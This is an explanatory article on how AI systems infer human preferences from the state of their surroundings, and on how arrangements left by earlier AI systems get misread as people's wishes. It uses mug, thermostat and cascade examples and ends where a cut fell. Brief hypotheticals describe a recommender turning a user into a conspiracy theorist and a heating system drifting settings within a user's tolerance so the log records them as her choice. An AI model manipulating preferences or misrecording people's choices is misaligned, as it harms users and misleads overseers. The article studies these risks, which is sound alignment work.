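# AI-made surroundings as false evidence of what people want

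## What does it mean to read people's wishes off the world?

AI systems that work for people have to estimate what those people want, and one source of evidence is the condition of the places where people live and work. For example, a new household robot empties Alice's dishwasher, finds mugs on the right-hand shelf of her kitchen cupboard, concludes that she wants them there and puts the clean ones beside them. This conclusion would be sensible if Alice had filled the cupboard herself, but her previous robot filled it. That robot had no instructions about mugs, so it picked a shelf, and Alice, who does not much care, left them there. The new robot is therefore treating the old robot's guess as evidence of what Alice wants.

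Preference inference means working out what a person wants from evidence such as their choices, their corrections or the condition of their surroundings. In one family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches what a person does and infers what they are trying to achieve. This is useful because preferences are hard to specify by hand, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out. The result is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each state a number for how much the person wants it. A state is how things stand at a given moment in an environment such as a home, a codebase, a feed or a file store. Alice's cupboard might score 5 when all its mugs are whole and 1 when one of them is in pieces. A robot that had learned this rule would be careful with mugs without being told to.

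AI-originated state means the parts of a state that an AI system chose, whether or not a person later accepted them. A predecessor is an earlier AI system, or an earlier session of the same one, whose choices left traces that a later system reads. Misattribution is treating a predecessor's choice as a person's. It can still produce a true belief by luck. If Alice happens to like her mugs on the right, the new robot is correct about her preference even though it mistook a predecessor's choice for hers.

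### Why designers want systems to do this

Instructions leave out most of what people want. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes an imaginary robot waiter whose reward function gives it one point for every dish it serves, with early points worth more so that it hurries. The robot might track dirt and oil over the furniture, knock down a cabinet of wine bottles on its way to the table, keep trying to serve during a power cut, or split each dish into several smaller ones to collect more points. In each case it would be working as designed. Its designers forgot to ask for clean furniture and unbroken bottles because people seldom think to mention things they always have.

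The robot needs to know which changes a person minds. Shah and Krasheninnikov argue that having it change as little as possible would not solve the problem, because people want many changes. If Alice asks for coffee, a robot that avoids all side effects might go out and buy a cup, since making one would use up water and affect the coffee machine.

Ordinary language has the same gaps, because speakers leave out whatever they expect a listener to supply. In an example from *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an agent told to "prepare an apple" must decide for itself whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it. Xu and colleagues tested AI models on 290 such preferences, and the hard part was finding out what the person wanted. The strongest of them planned some kinds of task almost without error when told the preference, but performance dropped sharply when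 the models had to infer it from a few demonstrations.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when instructions leave gaps in the rules rather than the goal. It took 48 computer tasks and compared a complete version of each with versions in which the goal, the background information or the constraints (such as keeping out of certain files) were vague or missing. With the constraints vague or missing, agents finished the job almost as often as before (down 2.1 percentage points) but obeyed the intended constraints far less often (down 73 points). Some of that fall was unavoidable because the scoring counted rules that the agent had never received, but anyone who gives a short instruction also leaves out rules they want followed. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the agents' own requests for clarification would still have left most of the violations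 in place.

When a person does not state a requirement and the agent does not ask, the agent can often find it by examining its surroundings. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests this with 205 scenarios in which a simple request hides such a requirement. For instance, someone who asks an agent to make room by clearing out old documents would not want to lose work still in progress or the only copy of a file, so a careful agent would check for both. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios. The failure rate overstates how often everyday requests go wrong, because the test includes only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. Still, the result shows why developers want agents that look around before they act.

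The other reason for inferring people's wishes from the state of the world is that they have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. The robot sees that the vase is intact, though Alice has been moving about the room for some time and would probably have broken it by now if she did not care about it. The robot can infer that she wants it intact and walk around it. It can also infer things to do. In another of the paper's examples, a basket of apples near an apple tree suggests that Alice wants apples picked, since someone must have put them in the basket. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) makes the same point about shoes in a neat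 row by the front door.

All of these inferences rest on effort. An unbroken vase, a full basket and a row of shoes each took somebody effort or care, and would be unlikely if nobody wanted them. Dust settles on the vase without anyone's effort, so a robot should conclude nothing from it. Putting the mugs in Alice's cupboard did take effort, but a machine did it. The mugs would be in the same place whatever Alice wanted, unless she wanted them elsewhere strongly enough to move them.

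Researchers already build household systems on this kind of evidence. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) argue that a tidying robot should learn its owner's system without detailed instructions, which would be a burden to give and to repeat for new objects and rooms. They collected arrangements of pantries, fridges, dressers and similar spaces from 72 people. Their robot combines earlier observations of the owner putting things away with the present positions of the objects. Only the observations show who did the arranging.

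Their data also include a case similar to Alice's. When several shelves were alike, people cared more about which objects stood together than about which shelf held them, and someone who grouped all the mugs might put them on either the left or the right shelf. People also place things out of habit or for practical convenience, two of the four considerations that *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) uses to account for household arrangements. So even when no robot has been involved, the arrangement of a shelf is an imperfect guide to what its owner wants. A robot that has to put the mugs somewhere turns the owner's indifference into a consistent pattern, which the next robot can mistake for a rule.

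### What the 2019 argument took for granted

In 2019, Shah and colleagues introduced the state of the world as a new source of evidence about what people want. Their algorithm treats the scene a robot finds as the result of a person's actions over some period, and looks for the reward function that best explains that scene. They acknowledged that the robot must know a lot for this to work. Without a model of how the world behaves, they wrote, it is hard to tell whether humans created a given feature of the scene at all.

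Shah and colleagues also named an exception. People want oxygen in the air, but nobody put it there, so an algorithm that looks for the results of human effort would miss that preference. They thought this had limited relevance to household robots. An earlier robot creates a different exception, which does matter in a kitchen. From the mugs, the learner infers a preference that people may not have, rather than missing one that they do have.

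In 2019 the designer of a household robot could reasonably assume that only people had arranged its surroundings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) still uses this premise. It gives three reasons why the state an agent finds on arrival carries information about human preferences, or will come to: past human activity has improved it, continuing human activity will push it towards what people like, and human preferences evolved to fit the Earth. The premise is adequate for the paper's purpose, which is to define how badly an AI system can damage what people have, because most of the built world is still human work. It is less reliable for a particular shelf, file or feed that an AI system was the last to handle.

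### Three cases that are easily confused

"The AI shaped the evidence" can mean three different things, and Alice's mugs can illustrate each of them.

In one version, described above, the state of the world reflects a machine's choice. The old robot put the mugs on the right, and the new robot mistakenly thinks Alice chose that spot. Alice's leaving them there is only weak evidence of what she wants, because she may never have noticed them or may have thought a dozen mugs weren't worth the trouble of moving.

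In another version, the old robot limited Alice's options by filling the left-hand shelf with plates. Alice then put the mugs away herself, on the right, because that was where they would fit. Even if the new robot saw her on camera placing every mug, it would be wrong to infer that she prefers the right. Jeon and colleagues treat each piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which a learner can interpret only if it knows the set. Often nobody writes the set down, so the learner has to assume one and may get it wrong.

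*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person chose from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one the shopper notices. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, fuller packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. Here the limit was the shopper's attention, but the inference fails in the same way if an AI shopping assistant never displayed the cheaper packet.

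The harm this does varies widely. Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in which a person demonstrates a route across a grid with patches of lava and a robot infers what the person cares about. For each type of mistaken assumption about the options, the median loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs shifted but usually not enough to change its actions. The worst losses came when the best option was closed to the person and the person also had options that the robot did not account for. In the most extreme case, the robot took the person's choice for the worst one available, and its beliefs moved towards the opposite of the truth. A machine that only removes options, without anyone noticing, produces a milder type of error on average, but one missing route could still do damage. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated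 a long one that crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and stopped short of the goal, and its beliefs ended up badly wrong.

In the remaining version, the person's wishes changed. After two years of reaching to the right for her mugs, Alice would now be annoyed to find them anywhere else. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models situations like this, in which an AI system's actions change the preferences people later use to judge it. In the paper's more worrying example, a system shows Bob conspiracy theories, which he did not want, until he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more of them.

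Only a recorded machine choice and a restricted set of options give false evidence in the plain sense. In both, the learner wrongly believes either that Alice chose or that she could have chosen otherwise, and it bases its estimate of her wishes on that mistake. If Alice has come to want her mugs on the right, a robot that infers this is correct. Whether a wish with that history should count as much as any other is a question about what people are owed, which better measurement would not settle. In a real kitchen the three will often be mixed, and each could partly explain the same row of mugs.

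### The loop

When one AI system reads a state that another has arranged, the process has four steps.

1. **Infer.** A system examines the state and estimates what the person wants. Where the evidence runs out, it falls back on a default.
2. **Act.** It arranges something in line with the estimate.
3. **Leave traces.** The arrangement stays behind, usually with no sign of who made it or how sure the maker was.
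4. **Infer again.** A later system, or the same one in a new session, examines the altered state and estimates what the person wants.

Most of the information is lost at the third step. The old robot's choice of shelf may have been little better than a guess, and any internal estimate it kept would have shown that doubt. But a mug on a shelf looks the same whether the robot was certain or guessing, so the next system can see the choice but not how uncertain it was.

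Tidying robots are the domestic example, though few homes have yet been tidied by one robot after another. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* presents a humanoid robot that tidies a living room. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that in later trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, the company's robots completed 56% of their attempts at household tasks. Startups are only beginning to test such machines in homes, and the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years.

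The conditions for the loop are already common in workplaces. Software agents extend existing code and tend to copy the way it does things, although *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) observes that such code shows what earlier developers chose and rarely why. More and more of those earlier developers are machines. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval. When an agent finds the same pattern in every function of a file, the team may have chosen that pattern deliberately, or another agent may have produced it out of habit.

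Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees, are an example from information environments. Those that learn by trial and error generally treat engagement, such as clicks, as the reward, as Carroll and colleagues describe. Suppose such a system predicts that Alice likes cooking videos and fills her feed with them. She clicks on a few because they are what the feed offers, and the next version learns from a log of those clicks. Although Alice made the clicks herself, a system that learns from the log without information about what the feed left out may treat the absence of clicks on gardening videos as a lack of interest in gardening.

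## How does an AI infer wishes from a state, and what fails when another AI arranged it?

Shah and colleagues' 2019 algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), infers a person's wishes from a single snapshot of their surroundings. It doesn't account for the possibility that an earlier AI system arranged those surroundings, so it attributes that system's choices to the person.

### From one snapshot to a reward function

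Suppose Alice has been moving about a room for T steps when a robot arrives. The robot sees the room's current state, s₀, but did not see what Alice did during those steps. RLSP then works as follows.

1. The designer describes each state by a few features, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on carpet. A reward function gives every feature a weight and adds up the results. The robot knows the features and has to find the weights, written together as θ (theta).
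2. The algorithm assumes that Alice is noisily rational: she usually, but not always, does what serves her wishes. The probability of each action rises exponentially with the total reward she can expect after taking it. If two actions are about equally good, she picks almost at random. If one is far better, she nearly always takes it.
3. The algorithm tries out some value of θ and imagines one complete history that ends in s₀. To find the probability of that history, it starts with the probability of the opening state. For every step it then multiplies by the chance that Alice would take that action if θ described her wishes, and by the chance that the world would respond as it did.
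4. Many histories could have led to the same snapshot, so the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all of them. The total is p(s₀ | θ), the probability of finding the room in this condition if θ is right.
5. The algorithm searches for the θ that makes this total as large as possible. It starts from a guess and keeps adjusting the weights in whichever direction raises p(s₀ | θ). To find that direction it averages over the possible histories, giving more say to the likelier ones.

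In symbols, with π for Alice's choices and P for the workings of the world, the third and fourth steps are:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(start) × ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The sum runs over every history that ends in s₀, and the product runs over the steps of each history.

An intact vase can be evidence that Alice cares about it. In an example with invented numbers, she would break the vase on half her trips across the room if she did not care about it, and on one trip in a hundred if she did. After ten trips, the chance that the vase is still whole would be about one in a thousand if she did not care and 90% if she did. An intact vase is therefore more than 900 times likelier if she cares. The carpet would look the same whatever she thought of it, so the robot should learn nothing from it about her wishes.

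The inferred weights are seldom enough to guide a robot on their own. The algorithm assumes that Alice steered the room towards s₀, so a robot that followed only those weights would often do best to stand still. Shah and colleagues therefore added the inferred weights to the reward for the task Alice had set, with an adjustable parameter for how much each should count.

### Five small test worlds

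Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares and small enough for a computer to consider every possible history. They compared it with three simpler policies. One only followed the instructions. Another was also penalized for any change to the features of the room. The third, relative reachability, was penalized for making other states harder to reach, such as by breaking something.

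| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy version | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard version | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
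| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room where a vase stood in the way, RLSP learned that broken vases are bad and went around the vase. It also learned a small positive reward for carpet, because Alice's likely routes happened to cross some.

The toy train tests whether an algorithm can tell what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. The train keeps moving along a fixed track. RLSP gave no weight to its position, since the train would have been there whatever Alice wanted. The policy that penalised any change immediately stepped on the train and broke it, which stopped its position from changing.

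In the apple test, the robot had no instructions. It found two apples in a basket that had been empty when Alice began. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples picked, and the robot went on picking them.

The battery test uses a train that stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Alice had started with two batteries and put one in the train. In the hard version, her instructions mentioned only the purple door. RLSP inferred that she wanted the train running, and the robot delivered the second battery. RLSP also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because either wish would explain why one was gone. The robot did the right thing despite a partly wrong belief, so good behaviour in a test does not prove that the inferred wishes are correct.

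RLSP failed to protect the far-away vase. Alice's route never went near it, so the intact vase was no evidence of whether she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. An untouched object is evidence of care only if the person had a chance to disturb it. The robot knew where Alice had started in these tests. When Shah and colleagues withheld that information, RLSP avoided the vase, because it then had to consider other starting points, some of which would have taken her past it.

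### What the robot has to know already

Shah and colleagues gave RLSP a complete model of how each gridworld behaves, which researchers call known dynamics. This model, P in the formula, lets the algorithm separate human effects from natural ones. An error in the model can reverse the conclusion. A robot that can tell a dusty vase from a clean one but does not know that dust settles by itself will infer that Alice wants her vase dusty. A robot with no such model could only preserve whatever patterns it saw. It might keep warning signs away from cliffs, since most cliffs have none.

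Other limits would remain even with a perfect model of the dynamics. Shah and colleagues point out that people make long plans, and that a robot that assumes too short a history may misread them. RLSP also treats the snapshot as the end of Alice's plan, so a robot that arrived the day before she moved house might decide that she likes a living room full of boxes. It might also carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one she set. Some wishes leave no trace at all. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) observe that a messy room does not show how clean Bob would like it to be if he has been too busy to tidy.

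The inferred reward would also work poorly as a utility function (a complete statement of goals for a powerful AI system to maximise). Without a good model of the mistakes people make, a system that maximised it could not do better than people had already done, and would mostly leave things as they were. Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias". It proposes that the robot use the observed state to form an initial belief about what the person wants, then update that belief as it interacts with them. If an earlier AI system arranged part of the status quo, a system with this bias would also tend to leave that arrangement in place.

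### Why the earlier AI's choices go to Alice

The formula attributes every change to either Alice's actions (π) or the natural workings of the world (P), and has no term for an earlier robot. P covers what happens when nobody acts, and mugs don't move onto shelves by themselves. If a mug has moved to the right-hand shelf, the only histories with any probability are those in which Alice carried it there. RLSP adds up those histories and chooses weights that make carrying mugs to the right rewarding for her. The arithmetic is sound, but because Alice is the only actor in the model, the robot's work is treated as hers.

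A correct formula would need another factor for the earlier robot's choices, whose effect depends on what the robot knew. If it picked a shelf knowing nothing about Alice, its probability of picking the right-hand one was the same whatever she wanted. The factor is then the same for every θ, so the mugs' position is no evidence of her wishes. If Alice had asked it to use the right-hand shelf, the mugs' position would be indirect evidence of what she wanted. A learner could treat the toy train as part of the natural dynamics because the train's movements never depended on Alice's wishes. It cannot simply do the same with a household robot, because the robot's choices may depend on them.

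A learner can sometimes tell from a snapshot that its model is wrong. When Shah and colleagues gave RLSP the wrong value of T along with a known starting state, it often detected that Alice could not have got from one state to the other in that time. If a robot rearranged the kitchen while the learner knew Alice was abroad, the learner would face a similar contradiction. But a household robot mostly does things that Alice could have done herself, and these fit the one-person model.

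More observations of the same kind would not necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of a person's behavior is not enough to determine what that person wants. Someone who pursues a goal well and someone who pursues the opposite goal in exactly the wrong way behave identically. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that choosing the simpler explanation does not reliably identify the right one, so a learner has to make assumptions about how people turn wishes into actions. A second, unseen actor adds another unknown. A right-hand shelf full of mugs is equally consistent with Alice liking them there while her robot sits idle and with Alice not caring where they go while her robot puts them there.

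### How upkeep can look like care

An AI can create false evidence just by keeping things as they are. Shah and colleagues varied how long RLSP assumed Alice had been acting. RLSP stayed unsure about her wishes when the assumed period was too short, but when it was too long, RLSP still learned correctly what the robot should not do, because the longer a vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that someone has been careful. With the invented numbers above, going from ten trips to twenty raises the ratio from about 900 to more than 850,000.

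Each trip past the vase is evidence that Alice cares about it only if she could have broken it on that trip. Suppose that an earlier robot moves the vase aside whenever she walks past and then puts it back. The vase will last the year whether or not she cares about it, but RLSP will infer that she was careful around it all year. The same would happen if the robot fetched everything for her, so that she rarely crossed the room. That case resembles the far-away vase, except that the learner wrongly assumes that Alice kept passing it. Each further month of the robot's protection increases the learner's confidence that she cares about the vase. Similarly, a software agent that restores any deleted file will preserve a folder that nobody wants, and the folder's age will then look like a reason to keep it.

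If RLSP overestimates how long a person has been acting, it infers weaker wishes to get things done. For example, if Alice picked only two apples and RLSP assumes she had 100 steps, it infers that she did not care much about apples, since she could have picked many more. The same overestimate makes it infer stronger wishes to leave things alone, and both effects add to the status quo bias.

### Eleven mugs

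Jeon and colleagues treat the state of the world as an implicit choice. Alice has in effect chosen s₀ from all the states in which she could have left the room. Each option stands for an even mixture of the histories that end in it, and the probability of choosing it rises exponentially with their average reward. RLSP differs slightly because it computes the probability of each history separately and then adds them up. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that can reach its goal by crossing a spotless carpet or following a paved path. Because the carpet is spotless, people must have kept off it on purpose, so the robot should too.

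This approach lets a robot combine the state with other evidence, such as corrections and demonstrations, by multiplying the probabilities. Jeon and colleagues state that the signals must be independent of one another given the person's wishes. Each signal must also be a choice that the person made. A shelf that a robot filled by copying Alice meets neither condition.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose Alice's first robot initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer the left or the right shelf, and that a person puts a mug on the preferred shelf 80% of the time. (In the noisily rational model, this corresponds to a reward difference of ln 4, or about 1.4.) Alice puts one mug on the right. She was four times as likely to do this if she prefers the right shelf (80% versus 20%), so the odds are now 4 to 1 that she does. The first robot goes with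 the likelier shelf and puts ten more mugs there.

Robot two then replaces it, sees eleven mugs on the right and takes each of them for a separate choice by Alice. It multiplies by four eleven times:

4¹¹ = 4,194,304, or about 4.2 million to 1 that she prefers the right.

The correct odds are still 4 to 1. Robot one would have put its ten mugs next to the first one whatever Alice preferred, so they are equally likely under either hypothesis and don't change the odds. Robot two double counts by treating evidence derived from an earlier observation as new and independent. It should be 80% sure of Alice's preference but is 99.99998% sure. If it did not know who had shelved the ten mugs, the right answer would lie between those two figures. A third robot that made the same mistake would start from an even fuller shelf.

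Now suppose Alice prefers the left after all and starts moving mugs there while robot two watches. Each move counts as a new choice and divides the odds by four.

| Mugs Alice has moved to the left | Robot two's odds | Correct odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 million to 1 for the right | 4 to 1 for the right |
| 1 | 1.05 million to 1 for the right | Even |
| 5 | 4,096 to 1 for the right | 256 to 1 for the left |
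| 10 | 4 to 1 for the right | 262,144 to 1 for the left |
| 11 | Even | 1.05 million to 1 for the left |

A learner with the correct model becomes undecided after one move, but robot two becomes undecided only after Alice has moved every mug in the cupboard. If it had not watched her and had only counted the mugs on each shelf afterwards, it would favour the right until the fifth move and the left from the sixth. These figures probably understate how strongly a correction indicates what Alice wants, because moving a mug takes effort, unlike leaving it in place.

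Robot two's false confidence affects whether it asks Alice where the next mug goes, but not which shelf it would choose on its own, because at 4 to 1 the right-hand shelf is already the better guess. With one chance in five of being wrong, asking is worthwhile if a misplaced mug would bother Alice more than five times as much as answering would. By robot two's estimate, the misplaced mug would have to bother her more than four million times as much.

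Robot two's figure could be too high even if Alice had shelved all eleven mugs herself. She may have put each new mug beside the last, as Ramachandruni and Chernova want a tidying robot to fit new pantry items in with those already there. The eleven mugs would then reflect one decision about where to put the first mug and ten decisions to match it. The problem is worse when a robot places the other ten, because Alice makes no new decision about any of them.

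### Have later methods made room for other agents?

Deep RLSP, the main successor to RLSP, was developed by Lindner, Shah and colleagues. It works in larger environments but still assumes a single actor. RLSP considers every possible history, which is feasible only in a tiny world. Deep RLSP instead samples likely histories by simulating backwards from the snapshot, using neural networks to predict what the person probably just did and what the world looked like before that. It then simulates forwards to see what someone with the currently inferred wishes would have done, and adjusts the weights until the two sets of histories match. It also learns the features itself.

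Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots, including a two-legged runner known as the cheetah. From a single snapshot of the cheetah running forwards, Deep RLSP learned to run and scored 4,591 points, compared with 13,236 for a system trained on the true reward. With ten snapshots it scored 6,917. It also learned from one snapshot to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. Each snapshot included the speed of every joint, which a photograph would not show. A cruder method, which ignored the past and rewarded states that resembled the snapshot, did much better than Deep RLSP at running backwards but could not reproduce the balancing.

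Lindner and colleagues took all of these snapshots from AI systems they had trained to run or balance, not from people. In a blog post also called *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) say that the "human" and the "robot" in the experiments were the same. This was a reasonable test of the algorithm because they could compare the result with a known goal. It also shows that the method recovers the aims of whatever shaped the state, whether or not that was a person. In a kitchen that a robot had arranged, it could attribute the robot's aims to Alice.

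Lindner and colleagues list their assumption of a single actor as a limitation. They write that real places result from many people acting at once, each constrained by the others, and that handling this will probably take new algorithms. They were concerned with several people, but an AI system that acted in the same place earlier raises the same difficulty.

A snapshot can reveal how many agents were present, at least in simple cases. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people 15 plans of a room with two piles of cookie crumbs and asked whether one person or two had been there. Their model compares how well one path through the room explains both piles with how well two paths do. The model's answers correlated with the participants' at 0.76, compared with 0.19 for a statistical model that used only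 surface features, such as the distances from the crumbs to the doors and goals. The correlation was 0.94 in an earlier experiment, where people inferred where a single visitor had come from and was going, so counting visitors seems harder to model.

RLSP has no step like this, and adding one would help when two agents leave traces that a single agent could not easily have left. It would help less with Alice's cupboard, because one person could easily have shelved eleven mugs, leaving no reason to infer a second agent. The model of Lopez-Brau and colleagues also assumes that every visitor moves efficiently towards a goal. That is as true of a robot as of a person, so the model can count agents but can't distinguish robots from people.

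Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, greatly reduced the computation this type of inference needs. They adapted a computer graphics technique that traces rays of light backwards from the camera, using it to trace an agent's path backwards from its current position. Ten samples per possible goal gave results comparable to those an earlier method needed more than 300,000 to reach. Their model still has only one agent.

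*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) addresses part of the problem with a system that has to work out what in its surroundings is an agent. The system uses an AI trained on one simple game as its template for how agents behave, then watches a grid in which another AI plays a different game while a decoy moves at random. After 35 rounds of training, it imitated the player well enough to nearly match its score, which means it had learned to ignore the decoy. Kuhn and colleagues have not tested it with several real agents. An earlier household robot would be harder to screen out than the decoy because it acts with a purpose. A system whose template is itself an AI might even recognise the robot as an agent more readily than it recognises Alice.

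Methods that model several agents need to watch them act. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses demonstrations of interacting agents' behaviour to infer what each agent wants, including how much it values the others' welfare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also work from observed actions, but those of a single person who is still learning how to get what they want. Ramachandruni and Chernova's tidying robot uses both observations of the owner and the current positions of objects in a partly filled space, but it treats those positions as evidence of the owner's preferences. None of these methods can determine from a full cupboard which mugs a person put there and which a machine did.

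## Does the error fade, persist or grow from one system to the next?

A robot that misreads Alice's cupboard will eventually have its own successor. Over many replacements, the original mistake can fade, persist or grow until the systems are nearly certain of it, depending on how much new evidence people provide and how much weight each system gives to what it inherited.

### When people keep supplying evidence

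A thermostat makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose Alice likes her home at 20 degrees and her first heating system guesses 23. Each later system estimates her wish from a mixture of her own choices and its predecessor's settings, and cannot tell them apart. As an illustration, not a description of any real product:

new estimate = (1 − a) × true wish + a × predecessor's estimate

If a is the AI-made share of the evidence, each generation multiplies the error by a, so after n generations the error is aⁿ times its original size.

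| AI-made share (a) | Generations to halve the error | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.003° | Practically none |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 1.05° | Practically none |
| 0.99 | 69 | 2.71° | 1.10° |
| 1 | Never | 3° | 3° |

The error fades whenever a is below 1, provided people keep contributing independently. How long that takes depends on what counts as a generation. If Alice replaces her heating system every five years, 69 generations will take 345 years. For a software agent that starts a new session every five minutes, they will take less than six hours.

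At a = 1, nothing pulls the estimate back towards what Alice wants. If each system also adds a random error of about 0.2 degrees, the errors accumulate, and after 100 generations the estimate will typically be about 2 degrees from where it started. At a = 0.9, the same errors would leave it about half a degree from what she wants. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) similarly reports that the long-run behaviour of models that train on their own outputs differs in kind depending on whether the training includes reference data, which comes from outside the loop.

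Human evidence reduces the error only to the extent that it is independent of the surroundings people find. Suppose half of the evidence comes from Alice's choices, but those choices are 80% imitation because she usually sets the heating close to where she found it. Then only a tenth of the evidence directly reflects what she wants, and the error takes 6.6 generations to halve instead of one.

Fading also applies only to a one-off mistake. Systems from the same maker may all err in the same direction, each adding to the error it inherits. If every system adds 0.1 degrees, the error settles at 0.1 ÷ (1 − a), which is 0.2 degrees at a = 0.5, 1 degree at a = 0.9 and 10 degrees at a = 0.99.

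*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes a richer simulation, of 100 writers who use AI help over 200 steps. The variety of their language fell at first and then levelled off, again between full recovery and collapse. When the shared AI model also kept updating, variety fell faster and settled lower. Personalisation preserved more variety. The final diversity score was about 0.057 when the personalised part of the feedback came from the whole population and 0.171 when it came from each writer.

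In the thermostat model, Alice's wish is fixed. If she comes to prefer 18 degrees, a chain of systems with a = 0.99 will need 69 generations to close half the gap. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises this worry for whole societies, where assistants that aim at previously inferred preferences could hold people to values they are leaving behind.

### Errors too small to correct

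Small errors can last longer than large ones because people mostly correct what bothers them. Suppose Alice prefers 20 degrees and changes the heating only when the system's setting is more than 1.5 degrees off. If the first system sets it to 23, she turns it down to 20 within a day, and the next system learns the right temperature. If the first system sets it to 21, she leaves it alone, and every later system learns 21.

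Her silence shows that 21 is within 1.5 degrees of what she likes, so her preference lies between 19.5 and 22.5. A system goes wrong if it treats the silence as consent to 21 in particular and counts it again every day. Suppose it assumes that someone who minded 21 would override it on one day in ten. After 30 days without an override, it will consider the silence about 24 times more likely if Alice is content with 21 than if she minds. In fact she would never override 21, so each day of silence after the first adds no information.

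A tolerance band also allows drift. A system that lowers the temperature by 0.1 degrees a month to save energy can go from 20 to 18.5 degrees in 15 months without anyone objecting. If Alice finally turns up the dial at 18.4, but only until the room is bearable, the log will record 18.5 as her own choice.

### When agreement stops carrying information

Economists have studied a similar problem among people since the early 1990s. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it with Ann, Bob and Carol, who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint that is right more often than not, and can see the earlier choices but not the others' hints.

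Ann follows her hint. If Bob's hint agrees with her choice, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both adopt, Carol knows that Ann's hint was favourable and that Bob's probably was, so she adopts even if her own hint is unfavourable. She is in an information cascade, which means her best choice is the same whatever her hint. The next person therefore learns nothing about her hint from her choice, and everyone after her faces the same decision.

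If each hint is right 80% of the time, as in the mug example, two adoptions put the odds at 6 to 1 in favour. An unfavourable hint reduces Carol's odds to 1.5 to 1, so she still adopts. A group like this settles on the wrong choice one time in seven, however long the queue grows. If people could see one another's hints, the risk would shrink towards zero as the queue grew.

Like Carol, an AI system that reads a state sees earlier choices without the doubts behind them. But Carol and her successors at least know that they are copying. The thousandth person is no surer than Carol was, so the error persists without growing. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that a small amount of new information can break the cascade.

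The error grows when people forget that their predecessors were copying too. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, model people who assume that each earlier choice reflects only that person's private information. When 100 diners in a row choose the same restaurant, a rational observer infers no more than two favourable hints, while a naive one infers 100. The third person in the queue counts the first person's hint twice, and the count doubles with each person after that, so the tenth counts it 256 times.

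Eyster and Rabin tested whether the error fades in a setting that should favour learning. Each person received a fresh hint, sometimes a very strong one, and took an action that revealed exactly how confident they were. Rational people always reach the truth eventually under these conditions, but in the simulations naive people ended up fully confident in the wrong answer 11% of the time. In a variant, three naive people take turns forever, so each receives endless private evidence. They can still settle on the wrong answer, and on average they would do better if they never watched each other.

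This result differs from the thermostat model's because *a* stays constant in that model, so any steady supply of independent evidence eventually corrects the error. Among naive learners, inherited confidence grows faster than new evidence arrives, so the effective value of *a* rises towards 1. Robot two learns naively when it counts eleven mugs as eleven choices.

### What engineers call data incest

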